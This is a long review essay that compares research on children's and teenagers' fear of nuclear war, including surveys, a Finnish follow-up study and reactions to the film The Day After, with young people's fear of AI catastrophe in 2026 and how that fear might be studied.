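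Some adults have since written down their memories of this fear. A writer in The National remembers having "nuclear night terrors" in the 1980s, holding their breath and listening for the window to shatter before the fire killed "my mum, baby sister and everyone else I've ever known". The writer imagined the family dying together, which may help to explain why teenagers in Toronto and California ranked a parent's death as their top worry, with nuclear war close behind. The two worries overlap because a nuclear war would kill parents too, although they are counted separately in a ranked list.

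In World Press Institute's *Time to make humankind great again*, a Finnish journalist recalls the "My Friends" books that children passed round in the 1980s. The books asked about favourite foods, plans for adult life and worst fears, and almost every child seemed to name nuclear war as their worst fear. No psychologist was involved, but children could presumably read the previous child's answers, and the journalist was remembering the books decades later.

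Most of this material comes from adolescents. Beardslee found only scattered evidence on children under 11, from videotaped class discussions, case reports and primary school teachers' accounts. He concluded that at least some young children worried about nuclear war, though probably a smaller share than among teenagers, and that nobody knew what the worry meant to them.

### Coles and the children of activists

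Robert Coles, who distrusted questionnaires, talked with children over several sessions and concluded that mainly the children of well-off activists feared nuclear war. Repeated talks have an advantage over a single interview because the child has time to bring up other things and the interviewer gets to know the family. Coles also suspected that some children were pretending to be afraid. He pointed out that even those who worried carried on with their usual activities.

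Coles thought the fear was sometimes real. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Moral Life of Children*, his 1986 book drawing on years of field notes, the "very real fears" of preteens come through in the conversations.

Readers cannot check Coles's conclusion about families or tell how many activists' children it rests on. Beardslee complained that Coles did not say how many children he had interviewed, how he had found them, how many of them he then wrote about, how long he had known them or how he had explained the interviews to them. *Time*'s book reviewer similarly objected, on literary grounds, that Coles expected truth to emerge by itself from children's "unexamined statements".

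Coles's companion volume, *The Political Life of Children*, suggests a looser link between children's politics and their parents'. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Coles insists that children's political views are not always a "carbon copy" of their parents', and one Polish girl, growing up under a government that tried to make its children communists, fantasised about dropping a Soviet missile on Warsaw.

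The Toronto survey tested his claim more directly. It compared students who felt fear almost every day with everyone else, and found no difference in whether their parents had been active. The frightened students also came from somewhat poorer homes, the reverse of what Coles would predict. But Goldenring and Doctor found that the most worried Californians had talked about nuclear war with their parents more often than their classmates had. Some children may have learned the fear at home, as Coles claimed, though he may have been wrong that nearly all of them had well-off activist parents.

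### Drawings from a competition archive

Children still draw mushroom clouds in pictures of war. "Mushrooms, cranes, and the fear of planetary destruction", published in *Critical Studies on Security* in 2026, examines drawings and poems from the archive of the charity Never Such Innocence. Patrícia Nabuco Martuscelli of the University of Sheffield and Leonardo Bandarra of the University of Duisburg-Essen wrote it with Katie Salari and Will Dalziel of the charity. According to the University of Sheffield's *New Study Reveals the Depth of Children's Nuclear Anxiety*, they looked at how children brought nuclear war into work about war in general. The study's main strength is that the children chose to include nuclear war themselves. Escalona took a similar approach in 1962 by asking about the future without mentioning the bomb.

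The archive comes from an annual competition for people aged 9 to 18, with a new theme each year. University of St Andrews' *How do children visualise 'Life after Conflict'?* (2022) reports that 3,181 children from 96 countries entered that year with poems, artworks, speeches and songs. The Sheffield summary gives no figure for how many drawings and poems the researchers analysed or what share of them showed nuclear weapons, so the study is evidence of what the entries depicted but not of how often they depicted it.

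The researchers found that children imagined the end of the world as "a tangible possibility" and saw nuclear war as a threat to the whole planet. The children also felt some responsibility for a world they believed adults were mismanaging. The Boston student who wrote about stupid adults in 1978 made a similar complaint.

The summary contrasts this with the Cold War, when children's fears supposedly attached to particular enemy nations. That contrast looks too sharp, because a student who was at school in 1978 wrote of "the world's final demise", which is a fear for the whole planet. The summary also reports a sharp resurgence of nuclear anxiety after recent wars. That may well be true, but competition entries are a weak measure of it because the theme and the children who enter change from year to year.

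It is hard to know what a drawing from an archive meant to the child who made it. Paper cranes became a symbol of peace through Sadako Sasaki, a girl from Hiroshima who folded them while dying of leukaemia after the bombing. NTI, an American organisation that works against nuclear weapons, describes a watercolour by Kotone, a 13-year-old from Japan, that shows a string of cranes floating in front of Hiroshima's ruined dome. It won a 2026 art contest that had cranes in its name. Kotone may have felt all the grief and hope in the painting, but a child can also learn to paint cranes from a contest like this. The mushroom cloud is also a stock image. *The Image of the Atomic Bomb's Mushroom Cloud in Picture Books* (2012) examined its place in children's books and suggested that, after more than fifty years, it might have lost its power to deter.

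Researchers can avoid some misreadings of drawings by asking children what they drew. Deguara (2024), in *I Don't Want War in My House*, had eight five-year-olds in Malta draw war and peace and filmed them as they drew and explained their pictures. The sample is tiny, but if a child draws a black shape, the researcher can find out whether it is a bomb.

*The Adult Gaze*, from the University of Sheffield, summarises an article co-written by Martuscelli and Alice König of St Andrews, which features entries to the same competition. In it, they warn that adults often edit or curate children's work for art and poetry competitions, which makes it hard to separate the child's view from the adult's. The charity, Never Such Innocence, aims to bring young people's views on conflict to politicians and other decision-makers, which gives entrants a reason to write and draw for that audience. It also runs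 a programme for the children of British service personnel, and these children may think about war more than most.

### Whether silence makes the fear worse

The researchers in the drawings study also argue that adults often avoid talking about nuclear weapons to protect children, and that this silence can make children more anxious because it leaves them to interpret frightening images on their own.

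The drawings cannot show whether parents' talk about nuclear war affects children's anxiety. A test would need to compare children whose parents talk about nuclear war with children whose parents do not, and measure how anxious each group is, preferably more than once. A competition entry doesn't record what the parents talk about or how anxious the child is, and a calm child who draws well might produce a very frightening picture.

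Older studies show that many children dealt with their fear of nuclear war alone. In a Swedish survey of 917 teenagers, 63 per cent seldom or never talked to anyone about their worries. Only 17 per cent thought adults were very worried about nuclear war, and 46 per cent thought adults were hardly concerned at all. Some of those adults surely kept quiet out of kindness, and their children mistook this for indifference.

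It is unclear whether talking would have made the teenagers less afraid. The Californians who talked most with their parents were also the most worried, the opposite of what we would expect if talking reduced fear. Perhaps the conversations frightened them, or perhaps frightened teenagers started the conversations. The same group was more hopeful that people could prevent a nuclear war, and scored better on questions about self-esteem and adjustment.

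Soviet children look similar. In 1983 the American psychiatrist Eric Chivian and colleagues, together with Soviet doctors, interviewed about 50 children at two summer camps and gave questionnaires to 293. The children had learned about nuclear war earlier than American children and knew more about it, and their families seemed to discuss it more. Almost 90 per cent found the prospect disturbing or very disturbing, and they were more pessimistic than the Americans about surviving a war. But 75 per cent felt positive about the chance of preventing one, compared with 25 per cent of the Americans. Family discussion cannot fully explain this optimism, because nearly all the Soviet children had also taken part in official peace education, and one of the camps was for children whom the authorities considered outstanding.

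Phyllis La Farge, an editor at *Parents* magazine, interviewed parents, teachers and children across the United States for a book published in 1987. According to Kirkus Reviews, her main conclusion was that children coped better with nuclear anxiety when their families were generally open and supportive. If she was right, a single talk about the bomb might do little in a family that doesn't otherwise talk openly.

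On this evidence, adults who keep silent leave children alone with their fear, and talking about it may help children feel less alone and more hopeful. Nobody has shown that talking lowers anxiety, so if a child is still worried after a parent brings up AI, the parent has not necessarily handled the conversation badly.

### What teenagers say about AI

Nobody seems to have studied young people and AI the way Goodman's group studied young people and the bomb. The closest equivalent is journalism. For NPR's *How do young people feel about AI?* (2026), reporters asked seven American teenagers what it was like to grow up and learn in the age of AI, and the written story quotes four of them. Charles Ansevin, 15, described ChatGPT as something like a friend, with whom he had "very meaningful" discussions. Tessa Klein, 18, valued it as a private tutor, which some students could not afford. Dorian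 Prado, 16, was "very against AI," saying that it made thinking optional and was "making us dumber." Dammie'on McColley, 18, worried that people would lose the only income they had to feed their families.

None of the four mentions extinction, but this is only weak evidence that teenagers were not thinking about it. The question was about growing up and learning, so it steered them towards school. NPR published the story in July, two months before Jacob Coxon's resignation brought the subject to millions of people. Five of the seven came from two places, a suburb of Cleveland and a pair of neighbouring towns in New Jersey.

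The extinction fears that Shammas reports in September are those of parents. Molly Kinder, a mother who read the warnings on her way back from school, was frightened for her children, but her account does not show what they thought. Adults in the 1980s were also quick to describe how the threat of nuclear war was affecting children without asking them.

An interviewer who asked teenagers about AI would have to work out which fear they meant. A 16-year-old who says there is no point in revising for exams might mean that AI will take the job she is studying for, which is McColley's worry applied to herself. She might mean that learning to write essays is a waste of time because a chatbot already writes better ones than she does. Or she may feel that if machines do all the clever things, people like her will not be worth much. Prado's complaint is similar, although he was defending thinking,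 not despairing of it. She might also expect everyone to be dead before she is 21.

Only the last of these is distress about AI doom. The others can hurt just as much, but they call for a different conversation. Reassurance about extinction would not help a girl who is worried about being useless. The nuclear interviews were less ambiguous. When a Boston teenager said he lived for the present because of the bomb, he was clearly talking about nuclear war. Still, the smokestacks in the 1978 essays show that "nuclear" had more than one meaning, and that an essay could reveal which one a student had in mind.

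### A bomb, an enemy and a homework tool

Beardslee thought adolescents found nuclear war hard to take in because it was abstract, lay outside their experience and required "an act of the imagination". They imagined it using the mushroom clouds of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and stories from films and television. Wertsch (2025), in *Nuclear fear and anxiety*, finds that these stories have repeatedly used three basic plots, which end in destruction, judgement or renewal.

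Because of those pictures, the fear in the interviews is of a bomb that will fall on a city and could come at any minute. A teenager can plan to live somewhere else, and a child can lie awake listening for it. In *End the nuclear threat until it ends us*, Mecele (2025) writes at 15 of checking the news every morning to see whether nuclear war will begin that day. Mecele had just attended the peace ceremony in Hiroshima and is not a typical teenager, but the habit closely resembles the one the Boston teenagers described.

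People have no shared picture of how AI would cause harm. A teenager who believes that AI will kill everyone has no obvious city to leave and no warning sound to listen for. This could make the fear easier to put aside, since there is no particular image to dwell on at night. It could also make the teenager harder to reassure, because the absence of war on the news doesn't show what a company is building. Both effects are guesses for now, and interviews could show which is more common.

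Who young people blame has also changed. American and Soviet children in the Cold War could blame each other's country, though the students in the Boston essays blamed adults in general or their own country. Young people distressed about AI mostly blame companies in their own country. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2026 and concluded that these companies' AI had become a routine part of how teenagers approach schoolwork. Some also talk to AI about their troubles, possibly including their distress over AI.

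Beardslee wrote that part of the pain of thinking about nuclear war was seeing oneself as "potentially both victim and perpetrator", because citizens paid for the weapons with their taxes. He was writing about adults, since 14-year-olds in 1983 did not pay for the weapons. A 14-year-old who hears that AI might kill everyone may have asked it for help with chemistry the night before. She might feel guilty about using it, or she might find the warning hard to believe because AI has always answered her politely.

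## Studies linking the fear to mental health

Suppose a 15-year-old dreads nuclear war every day and is also depressed. The dread may have caused the depression, or the depression may have come first and made the news seem more threatening. She may also have been prone to worry since she was small, and this may have led to both problems. Some young people fear nuclear war without being mentally ill, because the weapons exist and could kill them.

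Most researchers who tried to tell these cases apart ran cross-sectional studies, in which they measured fear and mental health at the same time. Very few have run follow-up studies, in which they measure fear first and the same people's mental health years later. Follow-up studies take longer and cost more.

### Conflicting results from the 1980s

In several surveys, nuclear worry seemed almost healthy. The most worried Californians in Goldenring and Doctor's study had higher self-esteem and were better adjusted, and according to Beardslee, the same pattern appeared in a second group of 250 teenagers from the suburbs of southern California. In Toronto, students who felt fear almost every day thought more about their own futures than other students did and were more likely to believe they could influence politics. The researchers were concerned about the students who said they felt no fear,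 because they expressed the most helplessness and had the least interest in planning ahead. In Chicago, students who raised nuclear issues did not differ from the rest in how well they coped, how much they used drugs or how often they broke the law.

*Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004), however, cites four earlier studies that linked the fear to psychological distress. One of them, from 1994, linked it to anxiety and bodily complaints in adolescents. A 1990s study of university students had mixed results. Students who feared war tended to be anxious in general, but they did no worse on a broader mental health scale.

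Some of this disagreement probably comes from the measures. Rating a worry, feeling afraid every day and raising the subject are different things, and a teenager may raise it only because they read the newspaper. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a teenager can have high self-esteem and still sleep badly.

Better measures would still not have shown whether the fear affected students' mental health. The worried Californians also talked to their parents about nuclear war more than other students did. If parents who discuss the news also tend to raise confident children, those children will be both more worried and better adjusted, even if the worry did nothing for them. An anxious temperament could produce the reverse pattern by making some teenagers both afraid of the bomb and prone to depression. Researchers can adjust for temperament or family life if they have measured them,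 but a single survey still can't show whether the fear came before or after the differences in mental health.

Beardslee wrote in 1986 that no study had shown that the nuclear threat caused serious mental illness in young people, and that no large study had investigated the question. He called for researchers to follow the same children over time.

### The Finnish follow-up

Poikolainen's group surveyed 1,518 pupils at ten high schools in Helsinki and Jyväskylä, Finland, between 4 December 1990 and 16 January 1991, the day before the Gulf War broke out. The pupils filled in a questionnaire in class. Those the researchers analysed were aged 15 to 19, with an average age of just under 17. One question was how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks, with six possible answers from "not at all" to "daily".

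In 1995 the researchers gave the same people the General Health Questionnaire, a screening test that covers recent strain, low mood, sleep lost to anxiety and lack of confidence. Anyone who scored at least 5 on its 36 items counted as having a common mental disorder. This is a low threshold, and 31 per cent of the sample met it. No clinician interviewed them, so many were probably distressed rather than ill. Poikolainen and colleagues found a link with fear even though, as they point out, counting people with mild or passing trouble should have made one harder to find.

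The researchers reported the link as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Odds are easy to mistake for percentages. If 10 per cent of unafraid people fall ill, their odds of illness are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. With an odds ratio of 1.5, the odds for afraid people are about 0.17, so about 14 per cent of them fall ill. In this example, odds that are "50 per cent higher" mean roughly four more ill people in every hundred.

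The table gives the Finnish results, with percentages calculated from the paper's raw counts. The range in brackets shows the values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Fear of nuclear war, winter 1990–91 | Number of people | Over the threshold in 1995 | Odds ratio before adjustment | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 | 1 |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.51 | 1.35 (0.88–2.05) |
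| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.27 | 2.01 (1.26–3.21) |

For the middle group the range includes 1, so after adjustment there may be no difference between occasional fear and none. The result is clear only for those who were afraid at least weekly. The paper describes their risk as twofold, which overstates it a little. Among the unafraid, 24 per cent reached the threshold, and an odds ratio of 2.01 raises that to about 39 per cent, or 1.6 times as many. Even before adjustment, most of those who had been afraid at least weekly were below the threshold in 1995.

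The researchers tested whether the link could come from sex, age, social class, self-esteem, recent life events, bodily symptoms, having someone to confide in, a sense that the future was meaningful and manageable, or a general tendency to be depressed. None of these made a significant difference once the others were in the model. Trait anxiety, a person's general tendency to be anxious, did make a significant difference, as did an immature defence style, meaning habits such as denial or blaming one's own feelings on other people. Trait anxiety predicted later trouble much better than fear of nuclear war did, with an odds ratio of 4.48 for the most anxious group compared with the least anxious.

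The study lost more people than its response rate suggests. The researchers report that 92 per cent of those eligible answered in 1995, but fewer than half of the original pupils had agreed to a follow-up. The final 626 were about 42 per cent of those who had answered the first time. The pupils who stayed anonymous were similar to the volunteers in anxiety, depression and self-esteem, and had slightly fewer bodily symptoms. That is reassuring, although the researchers don't list fear of nuclear war among the things they compared.

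### What else could explain the Finnish result

The timing makes it unlikely that the distress measured in 1995 caused the fear reported in 1990, but earlier distress could have caused both. The researchers did not give the General Health Questionnaire at the start, so they could not tell who was already over its threshold. They removed 23 people who had used mental health services by the end of 1991, but a teenager can be miserable for years without seeing anyone about it. The questions on trait anxiety and depression only partly fill this gap, because a short questionnaire measures temperament imperfectly, and any differences it misses can still look like effects of fear.

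The researchers argue that other factors can explain little of the association, because adjustment barely changed the odds ratio. This is reasonable for the factors they measured but less convincing for those they didn't, such as trouble at home or mental illness in a parent.

The list of measures also includes no other specific fear, a gap that matters more for any comparison with AI. If the researchers had asked how often pupils feared cancer or a parent's death, those fears might have predicted later distress just as well. That would suggest nuclear war was only one of the things that vulnerable teenagers worried about in the winter of 1990.

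By 1995 the Soviet Union had dissolved and nuclear fear had fallen, at least among the American seniors whom researchers surveyed every year. If the fear itself caused the harm, the harm outlasted much of the threat. This could happen if, for example, a teenager got into the habit of lying awake worrying and never lost it. But the result is at least as easy to explain if the fear was an early sign of a lasting vulnerability. The paper's title says that fear "increases the risk", but its conclusion allows for both explanations.

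A longer German study, *Adolescent political activism and long-term happiness* (Boehnke and Wong, 2011), began in 1985 with 14-year-olds and surveyed them seven times over 21 years. Those who had rated the nuclear threat as high but hadn't joined the peace movement reported worse mental health in midlife than activists of the same age. This finding bears on whether acting on the fear protects people, but it doesn't show whether worried teenagers fared worse than unworried ones.

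Whichever explanation is right, the Finnish data give a reason to ask teenagers who often fear nuclear war how they are doing more generally. The data are weak evidence that the fear causes illness, and they give almost no reason to be concerned about a teenager who thinks about nuclear war now and then.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and put its nuclear forces on high alert within days. Researchers in nearby countries soon began asking people about nuclear war again, using standard screening tests for depression and anxiety that did not exist in the 1980s.

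*Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) surveyed 3,091 adults aged 18 to 74 in the third week of March. The sample matched the German population in age, sex and region. People rated their worry about a nuclear war from 0 to 4, and each extra point was associated with 1.54 times the odds of probable anxiety and 1.22 times the odds of probable depression. If 10 per cent of people at one level of worry had each condition, about 15 per cent at the next level up would have probable anxiety and about 12 per cent would have probable depression. These odds ratios can't be compared with the Finnish ones, because each describes a single step on a scale and the Finnish figures compare whole groups.

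Fear of conventional war had slightly stronger links with depression and anxiety than fear of nuclear war did. People who feared one kind of war nearly always feared the other, so the survey can't isolate any link specific to nuclear weapons. The researchers adjusted for health, habits and circumstances, but not for whether people had been anxious before the invasion. They accept that depression and anxiety could be causing the fear.

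The German averages also show that being fairly worried about nuclear war was typical in March 2022. People without probable anxiety rated their worry at 2.3 out of 4 on average, above the midpoint of the scale, while those with probable anxiety averaged 2.9. Most people who were fairly worried had no sign of an anxiety disorder.

The participants in the Czech study were closer in age to the people this comparison is about, though still too old. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* (Riad, Drobov and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 591 university students in March and April 2022. About 42 per cent agreed that they often felt depressed at the possibility of a nuclear war. Agreement correlated at 0.38 with anxiety symptoms and 0.27 with depressive symptoms, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both links are moderate, so many students must have been gloomy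 about nuclear war without being especially anxious, or the other way round.

The wording probably strengthens the link a little, because students who feel depressed about most things have an obvious reason to agree with a statement that they feel "depressed". Riad and colleagues also recruited through social media and student unions, so students who were upset about the war may have been more likely to take part. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the symptom scores, and that they measured only an immediate reaction to the invasion.

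In their tables, anxiety seems to be more closely related to being upset about a catastrophe than to expecting one, though the researchers don't discuss this much. On an anxiety scale that runs to 21, students who often felt depressed about nuclear war scored 3.7 points higher than those who did not. Students who thought a nuclear war in their lifetime was very likely scored 2.5 points higher than those who disagreed. For the belief that mankind was on "a sure track to self-destruction", the gap was only 2 points. This roughly fits the weak relationship between concern and despair among American seniors. Someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone may therefore be less troubled than the belief suggests.

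### What scales of AI anxiety measure

Psychologists have published several scales of AI anxiety, with questions mostly about work and study. A standard one, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, has 21 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Eight are about learning to use AI, six about jobs and related worries, four about misuse and unforeseen social effects, and three about humanlike machines. A student who expects AI to kill everyone but finds it easy to use could therefore score much lower than one who dreads unemployment and computing courses but has never thought about extinction.

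Researchers have occasionally used the scale with school pupils. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) surveyed 109 secondary school students using 11 of the scale's items, all from the parts on learning and jobs. The students agreed most with the statement that AI might make people "even lazier", rating it 4.46 out of 7 on average. Their anxiety about learning to use AI was modest. They may have had worse fears that the survey missed, because it left out the parts of the scale on misuse and humanlike machines, and no part of the scale covers extinction.

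Other studies define the threat in a similar way. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* treats it as possible harm to a student's own opportunities, abilities, career or status. The questionnaire behind *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* includes fear of a "cybernetic revolt", but only three items cover it, among dozens on other subjects. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), people in universities and industry rated one of the few direct statements about catastrophe, "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind", from 1 to 10. This item measures belief, which the Czech evidence suggests is a poor substitute for asking about distress.

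*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, gives more attention to fear of catastrophe. It divides AI anxiety into five kinds: existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future, and anxieties about competence, jobs, loss of control over opaque systems, and the boundary between people and machines. Researchers who add all five into a single score lose these distinctions.

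### Studies of AI fear and mental health

The first attempt to measure existential anxiety about AI is now mainly useful as an example of how such a survey can go wrong. For *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. They used an existing questionnaire about death, guilt and meaning, and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" in front of every statement. They concluded that 96 per cent had anxiety about death in connection with AI, yet nearly half of the sample said they were unaware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT. When given the statement that they knew life had meaning, 82 per cent answered "no", which suggests that the added words confused people. The researchers had no comparison group who answered the questionnaire without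 the added words, and they did not measure depression or anxiety disorders.

A survey from July 2023 somewhat supports the idea that vulnerability comes before the fear. *From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,849 young adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine, average age 21. Those who found uncertainty hard to bear were more afraid of AI and of robots that act on their own. Difficulty with uncertainty is a fairly general trait that also goes with anxiety disorders, so it seems more likely to feed a fear of AI than to result from one. But the survey was cross-sectional, and participants had shared the link among friends.

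More recently, Jin, Wu and Jin (2026), in *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students*, surveyed 1,610 students in November 2025 using the 21-item scale. They mapped which symptoms of depression and AI anxiety occurred together. The symptoms that most strongly linked the two conditions were fatigue, from depression, and fear of falling behind in AI, from AI anxiety. This link could plausibly arise without any fear of extinction.

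The researchers then used a statistical method to estimate which symptoms might influence others. It suggested that fatigue led to the fear of falling behind, but the direction figure was 0.55, where 0.5 would have meant no preference either way. Because the students gave all their answers at once, no method can reliably establish which symptom came first, and Jin and colleagues present the direction only as a possibility. They also cite a study that followed students over time, in which depression predicted later dependence on AI but dependence did not predict later depression. Dependence on AI is a different problem from fear of it, but here too the mental health trouble came first.

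*Social Media Fatigue and Depressive Symptoms Among Chinese University Students* also found that students with more AI anxiety had more depressive symptoms, and that the link was stronger among those who rated their own social status higher. Jo concludes in a review that studies of this kind cannot show whether AI anxiety causes psychiatric symptoms, and prefers to treat it as a stress that can set off or worsen existing problems.

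None of these studies isolates the fear that AI will kill everyone and relates it to depression, anxiety or sleep in people under 18. The closest is a single case in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), an analysis of online posts. A younger user described growing anxiety after reading what experts said about extinction, with panic about the future, fear for family members and a loss of meaning. The case is evidence that such distress exists, but not of how common it is or how the user was doing before reading the experts.

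### The follow-up study that is missing

No published follow-up study has measured young people's fear of AI catastrophe and then their mental health. A good one would survey a national sample of pupils aged about 12 to 17, starting with open questions like those used in Toronto. All pupils would then report how often they had felt afraid of an AI catastrophe in the past month, much as the Finns did for nuclear war.

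At the same session, the pupils would answer standard questions about depression, anxiety and sleep, which would fill the largest gap in the Finnish study. They would also rate other fears, such as war and the death of a parent. If fear of AI predicted later illness no better than those fears did, it would probably reflect a general tendency to worry. The researchers would repeat the full questionnaire about every six months, and a clinician would interview some of the pupils, because a questionnaire can't diagnose a disorder.

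The study would have to be large. Anxiety is common among American teenagers, according to ABC News' *1 in 6 teens report anxiety symptoms and many go without help* (2026). Suppose that one pupil in ten was often afraid of AI, that one in six of the others had anxiety symptoms at follow-up, and that the true odds ratio was 1.5. About 23 per cent of the frightened pupils would then have symptoms. By the usual statistical standards, nearly 4,000 pupils would have to complete the study for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

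The quickest way to start would be to add these questions to a study that is already following teenagers. It would have records of their mental health from before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's warning spread, so researchers could check whether the pupils it frightened had already been anxious. An unmeasured difference between frightened and unfrightened pupils could still mislead the researchers. They could not ethically remove that doubt by frightening children at random, but they could choose by lot which distressed pupils got help with the fear straight away and which got it a few months later. If the help at first reduced only the fear of AI, and sleep and mood then improved, that would be much better evidence that the fear had been doing harm.

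## Studies of films, news and online media as sources of fear

When a frightening broadcast is announced in advance, researchers can measure people before and after it. Several teams of psychologists and political scientists had questionnaires ready when the American network ABC showed *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. Nobody had questionnaires ready for the AI warnings of September 2026, which came without notice, so the film's effects on its audience are the best available guide to how those warnings might have affected people.

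### The film and the alarm before it

The first half of *The Day After* follows ordinary people in and around Kansas City, including a surgeon and a farming family preparing for a daughter's wedding, until the missiles arrive. In the second half, most of the main characters get radiation sickness. At the end, the dying surgeon weeps in the ruins of his home while a stranger comforts him. ABC had cut some of the worst footage, including a shot of a mother and baby at a window during the blast.

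Warnings to parents began well before the broadcast. Currence (1983), in *Educators Issue 'Parent Advisory' On Post-Nuclear-War TV Program*, reported that the National Education Association, a teachers' union, had issued the first parent advisory in its history. Its president said parents should "under no circumstances" let children watch alone. Educators for Social Responsibility considered the film unsuitable for children under 12 and wanted those aged 12 to 16 to see it only with adults. Another union, the American Federation of Teachers, called it "scare-tactic material" and would have preferred a documentary. The Appendix quotes a memo in New York City's schools saying that adults can promise children that ghosts and vampires don't exist, "but the threat of nuclear war is real".

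Doctors and officials prepared for the film to distress viewers. Psychiatric and paediatric associations issued warnings, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency put on extra staff. Overpeck (2012) reports in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*, a history of how audiences received the film, that members of Physicians for Social Responsibility cleared their schedules for the next day to see distraught viewers. According to Mental Floss, one of the film's actors came on screen just before it began, called it "unusually disturbing" and advised parents to take young children away from the television.

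The hotlines received few calls from distraught viewers, though one operator in the Washington area told a reporter, "We anticipated a panic." Thomas Boll, who surveyed health facilities for referrals connected with the film, found no effect and called the warnings "gratuitous and over-exaggerated". Dorothy Singer, a Yale researcher who had given some of those warnings, replied that there would have been many more problems without them, because many parents had kept their children from watching the film or had watched it with them.

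Singer may have been partly right, but the calm is not evidence for her argument, because a panic would also have seemed to prove her right. Her argument needs other evidence, such as a comparison between families who got the advice and families who did not, and nobody seems to have made one.

Most viewers were calm, but readers of the next day's newspapers could easily have missed this. Overpeck found that many stories opened with upset viewers, even when they went on to describe as many who had reacted calmly to the film.

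### Who became more worried

Watching *The Day After* made people more anxious about nuclear war, at least for a while. For *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, Nelson and Slem (1984) gave 370 university students a questionnaire eight days before the broadcast and again ten days after it. They did not tell the students what the study was for, and they asked who had seen the film only after the second questionnaire. Only the students who had watched it became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects.

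This is a good design, given that nobody could randomly assign students to watch the film. News events would have affected both groups, and because the researchers had measured the students beforehand, existing differences in anxiety could not explain the change. But the students chose whether to watch, and the dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to see the film. It also found no effect of watching it, so not all the evidence shows an increase.

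In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) measured the moods of 37 volunteers, aged 15 to 47, immediately before and after they watched the film. Their average score on a standard questionnaire of current anxiety, which runs from 20 to 80, rose from 41 to 55. Depression and hostility rose too. But the study had no comparison group, about half the volunteers watched at a Unitarian church that had advertised a showing, and about a third of all 37 were active in groups concerned with nuclear war.

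The researchers also compared their results with an older experiment in which students watched a film of accidents in a woodworking shop. Men's anxiety rose by 14 points after the woodworking film, compared with 11 after *The Day After*. The samples were too different for a strict comparison, but much of the rise in anxiety after *The Day After* may have come from seeing people badly hurt, whatever the cause.

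### The film or the publicity

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) found the largest effects in a household survey, reported in *Fallout From The Day After*. They questioned people two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they had less chance of surviving a nuclear war, were less keen to survive one, and felt less able to do anything about it personally. The researchers described these reactions as depressive. Even so, people were more likely than before to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

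Many of these changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak thought the publicity was responsible, which is plausible, since people had argued about the film in newspapers and on television for weeks. But other news could have had the same effect. For example, Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. The survey had no group of people who had missed both the publicity and the other news.

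*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey that found almost no change in opinion after the film. Interviewers reached 510 people on the evening of the broadcast before the film started and another 418 after it ended. Opinions about how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be did not change, and neither did support for a nuclear freeze.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. By the evening of the broadcast, Adams's first group had already been exposed to weeks of controversy. If the publicity caused much of the change, Adams began surveying too late to detect it, while Schofield and Pavelchak began early enough to detect at least some of it. This can't explain Nelson and Slem's finding that only viewers changed. Perhaps the controversy made most people think about nuclear war and the film made some of them afraid, but no single study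 measured both effects.

For September 2026, the whole-sample result is the more worrying of the two, because it would mean that a teenager could pick up some of the gloom from the public reaction without reading the original warning. Keeping a child away from one post would then do little to protect them.

### What people did afterwards

Both sides in the argument over nuclear weapons expected *The Day After* to move the public. Campaigners for a freeze organised viewing parties, and one boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue", while conservatives feared hysteria. Neither side's expectations were met. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement.

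The only clear shift in the telephone survey favoured President Reagan. Before the film, 47 per cent of people declined to name either Reagan or the Democrat Walter Mondale as more likely to preside over a nuclear war, and afterwards 58 per cent declined. Reagan's Secretary of State, George Shultz, may have helped by appearing on ABC straight after the film to explain that preventing such a war was already American policy.

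In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) predicted that the film would weaken viewers' intention to stop nuclear war, because it frightened them without showing how to remove the threat. The study tested 63 undergraduates before and after they watched the film and compared them with 316 who had not seen it. The viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while the non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. Steyaert suggested that the non-viewers had been imagining nuclear war in milder terms than the film showed, but a chance difference between groups of students seems about as likely.

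Schofield and Pavelchak's result also fits the prediction poorly, since people in their survey felt less able to help but intended to do more. However, the lack of any visible surge in activism suggests that most people did not act on those intentions.

### How long it lasted

Daniel and colleagues asked their volunteers to repeat the mood questionnaires 72 hours after the film. Nineteen did so, and their average anxiety, which had risen from 44 to 56, had fallen to 42. The other 18 dropped out, and the researchers could not find out why. If those 18 were the ones who were still upset, the results overstate the recovery.

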